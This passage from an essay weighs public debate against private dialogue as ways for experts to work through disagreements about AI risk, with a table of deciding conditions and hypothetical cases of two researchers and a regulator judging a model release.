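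Another worry is that giving two people equal time makes their views look equally good. This would matter a great deal if nearly all the evidence were on one side, but experts disagree widely about AI risk, and neither camp is a tiny fringe. Debate is also more prone to this problem than dialogue, because its rules usually guarantee equal time, as they did for the opening speeches in Toronto. Two people in a dialogue can spend a whole hour on one doubtful premise if their disagreement depends on it.

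The hardest objection to answer is that the public needs to see people challenge these claims. A catastrophe would harm everyone, as would giving up useful technology for no reason, and a private conversation between experts doesn't inform the public. The experts can publish what they agreed on, as the *AI 2027* camp did with Narayanan and Kapoor. An interviewer can also put objections to a speaker, as Kestin did at Harvard. But a committed opponent has a stronger motive than an interviewer to find the flaw in an answer and keep pressing, and if Nemeth is right, listeners will think harder about objections from someone who believes them.

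### Choosing between debate and dialogue

No experiment has compared adversarial argument with dialogue on AI risk, so advice about when to use each has to draw on evidence from other subjects. Four conditions seem to matter most.

| Condition | Favours debate | Favours dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Audience | Undecided people need to hear both cases under challenge | Nobody is watching, so the participants can change their minds cheaply |
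| Answer | People can check it soon | Nobody can check it for decades |
| Good faith | One side may be misleading people, and an opponent can expose it | Both sides would rather learn the truth than win |
| Decision | It is due soon, and the options are clear | It isn't due yet, or people are still working out the options |

An audience helps debate only if the aim is to inform the audience. Speakers who want to learn from each other should talk in private, where it is easier to concede a point.

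Good faith improves both formats, and the groups that solved the card problem probably had plenty of it, but dialogue depends on it more. In a double crux, for example, a dishonest partner could waste the other person's time by making up a crux. A dishonest opponent can do less harm to a debater, though one who speaks well can still win the vote.

Debate suits a group with a deadline, because someone has to choose and hearing each option attacked is a quick way to find its faults. But a group short of time may also settle on whatever most members already prefer, which is how groups miss the best candidate in the hiring task. The groups that disagreed chose better but took longer, so an organiser should allow time for disagreement.

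Often some conditions favor dialogue and others favor adversarial argument, and then people can use both. Ines and Piotr might talk privately until they find that much of their disagreement depends on whether testers can catch planted faults. Dialogue suits that stage because nobody is watching and no decision is due. They can then argue as hard as they like about how to run a trial of this, because the result will show which of them predicted it better.

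A regulator who has to decide by Friday whether a company may release a new model has no time for eight weeks of video calls, and the company has money at stake. The regulator should hear from experts who sincerely disagree, let them question each other, and ask each of them for a probability. The regulator should then judge the arguments rather than put them to an audience vote.
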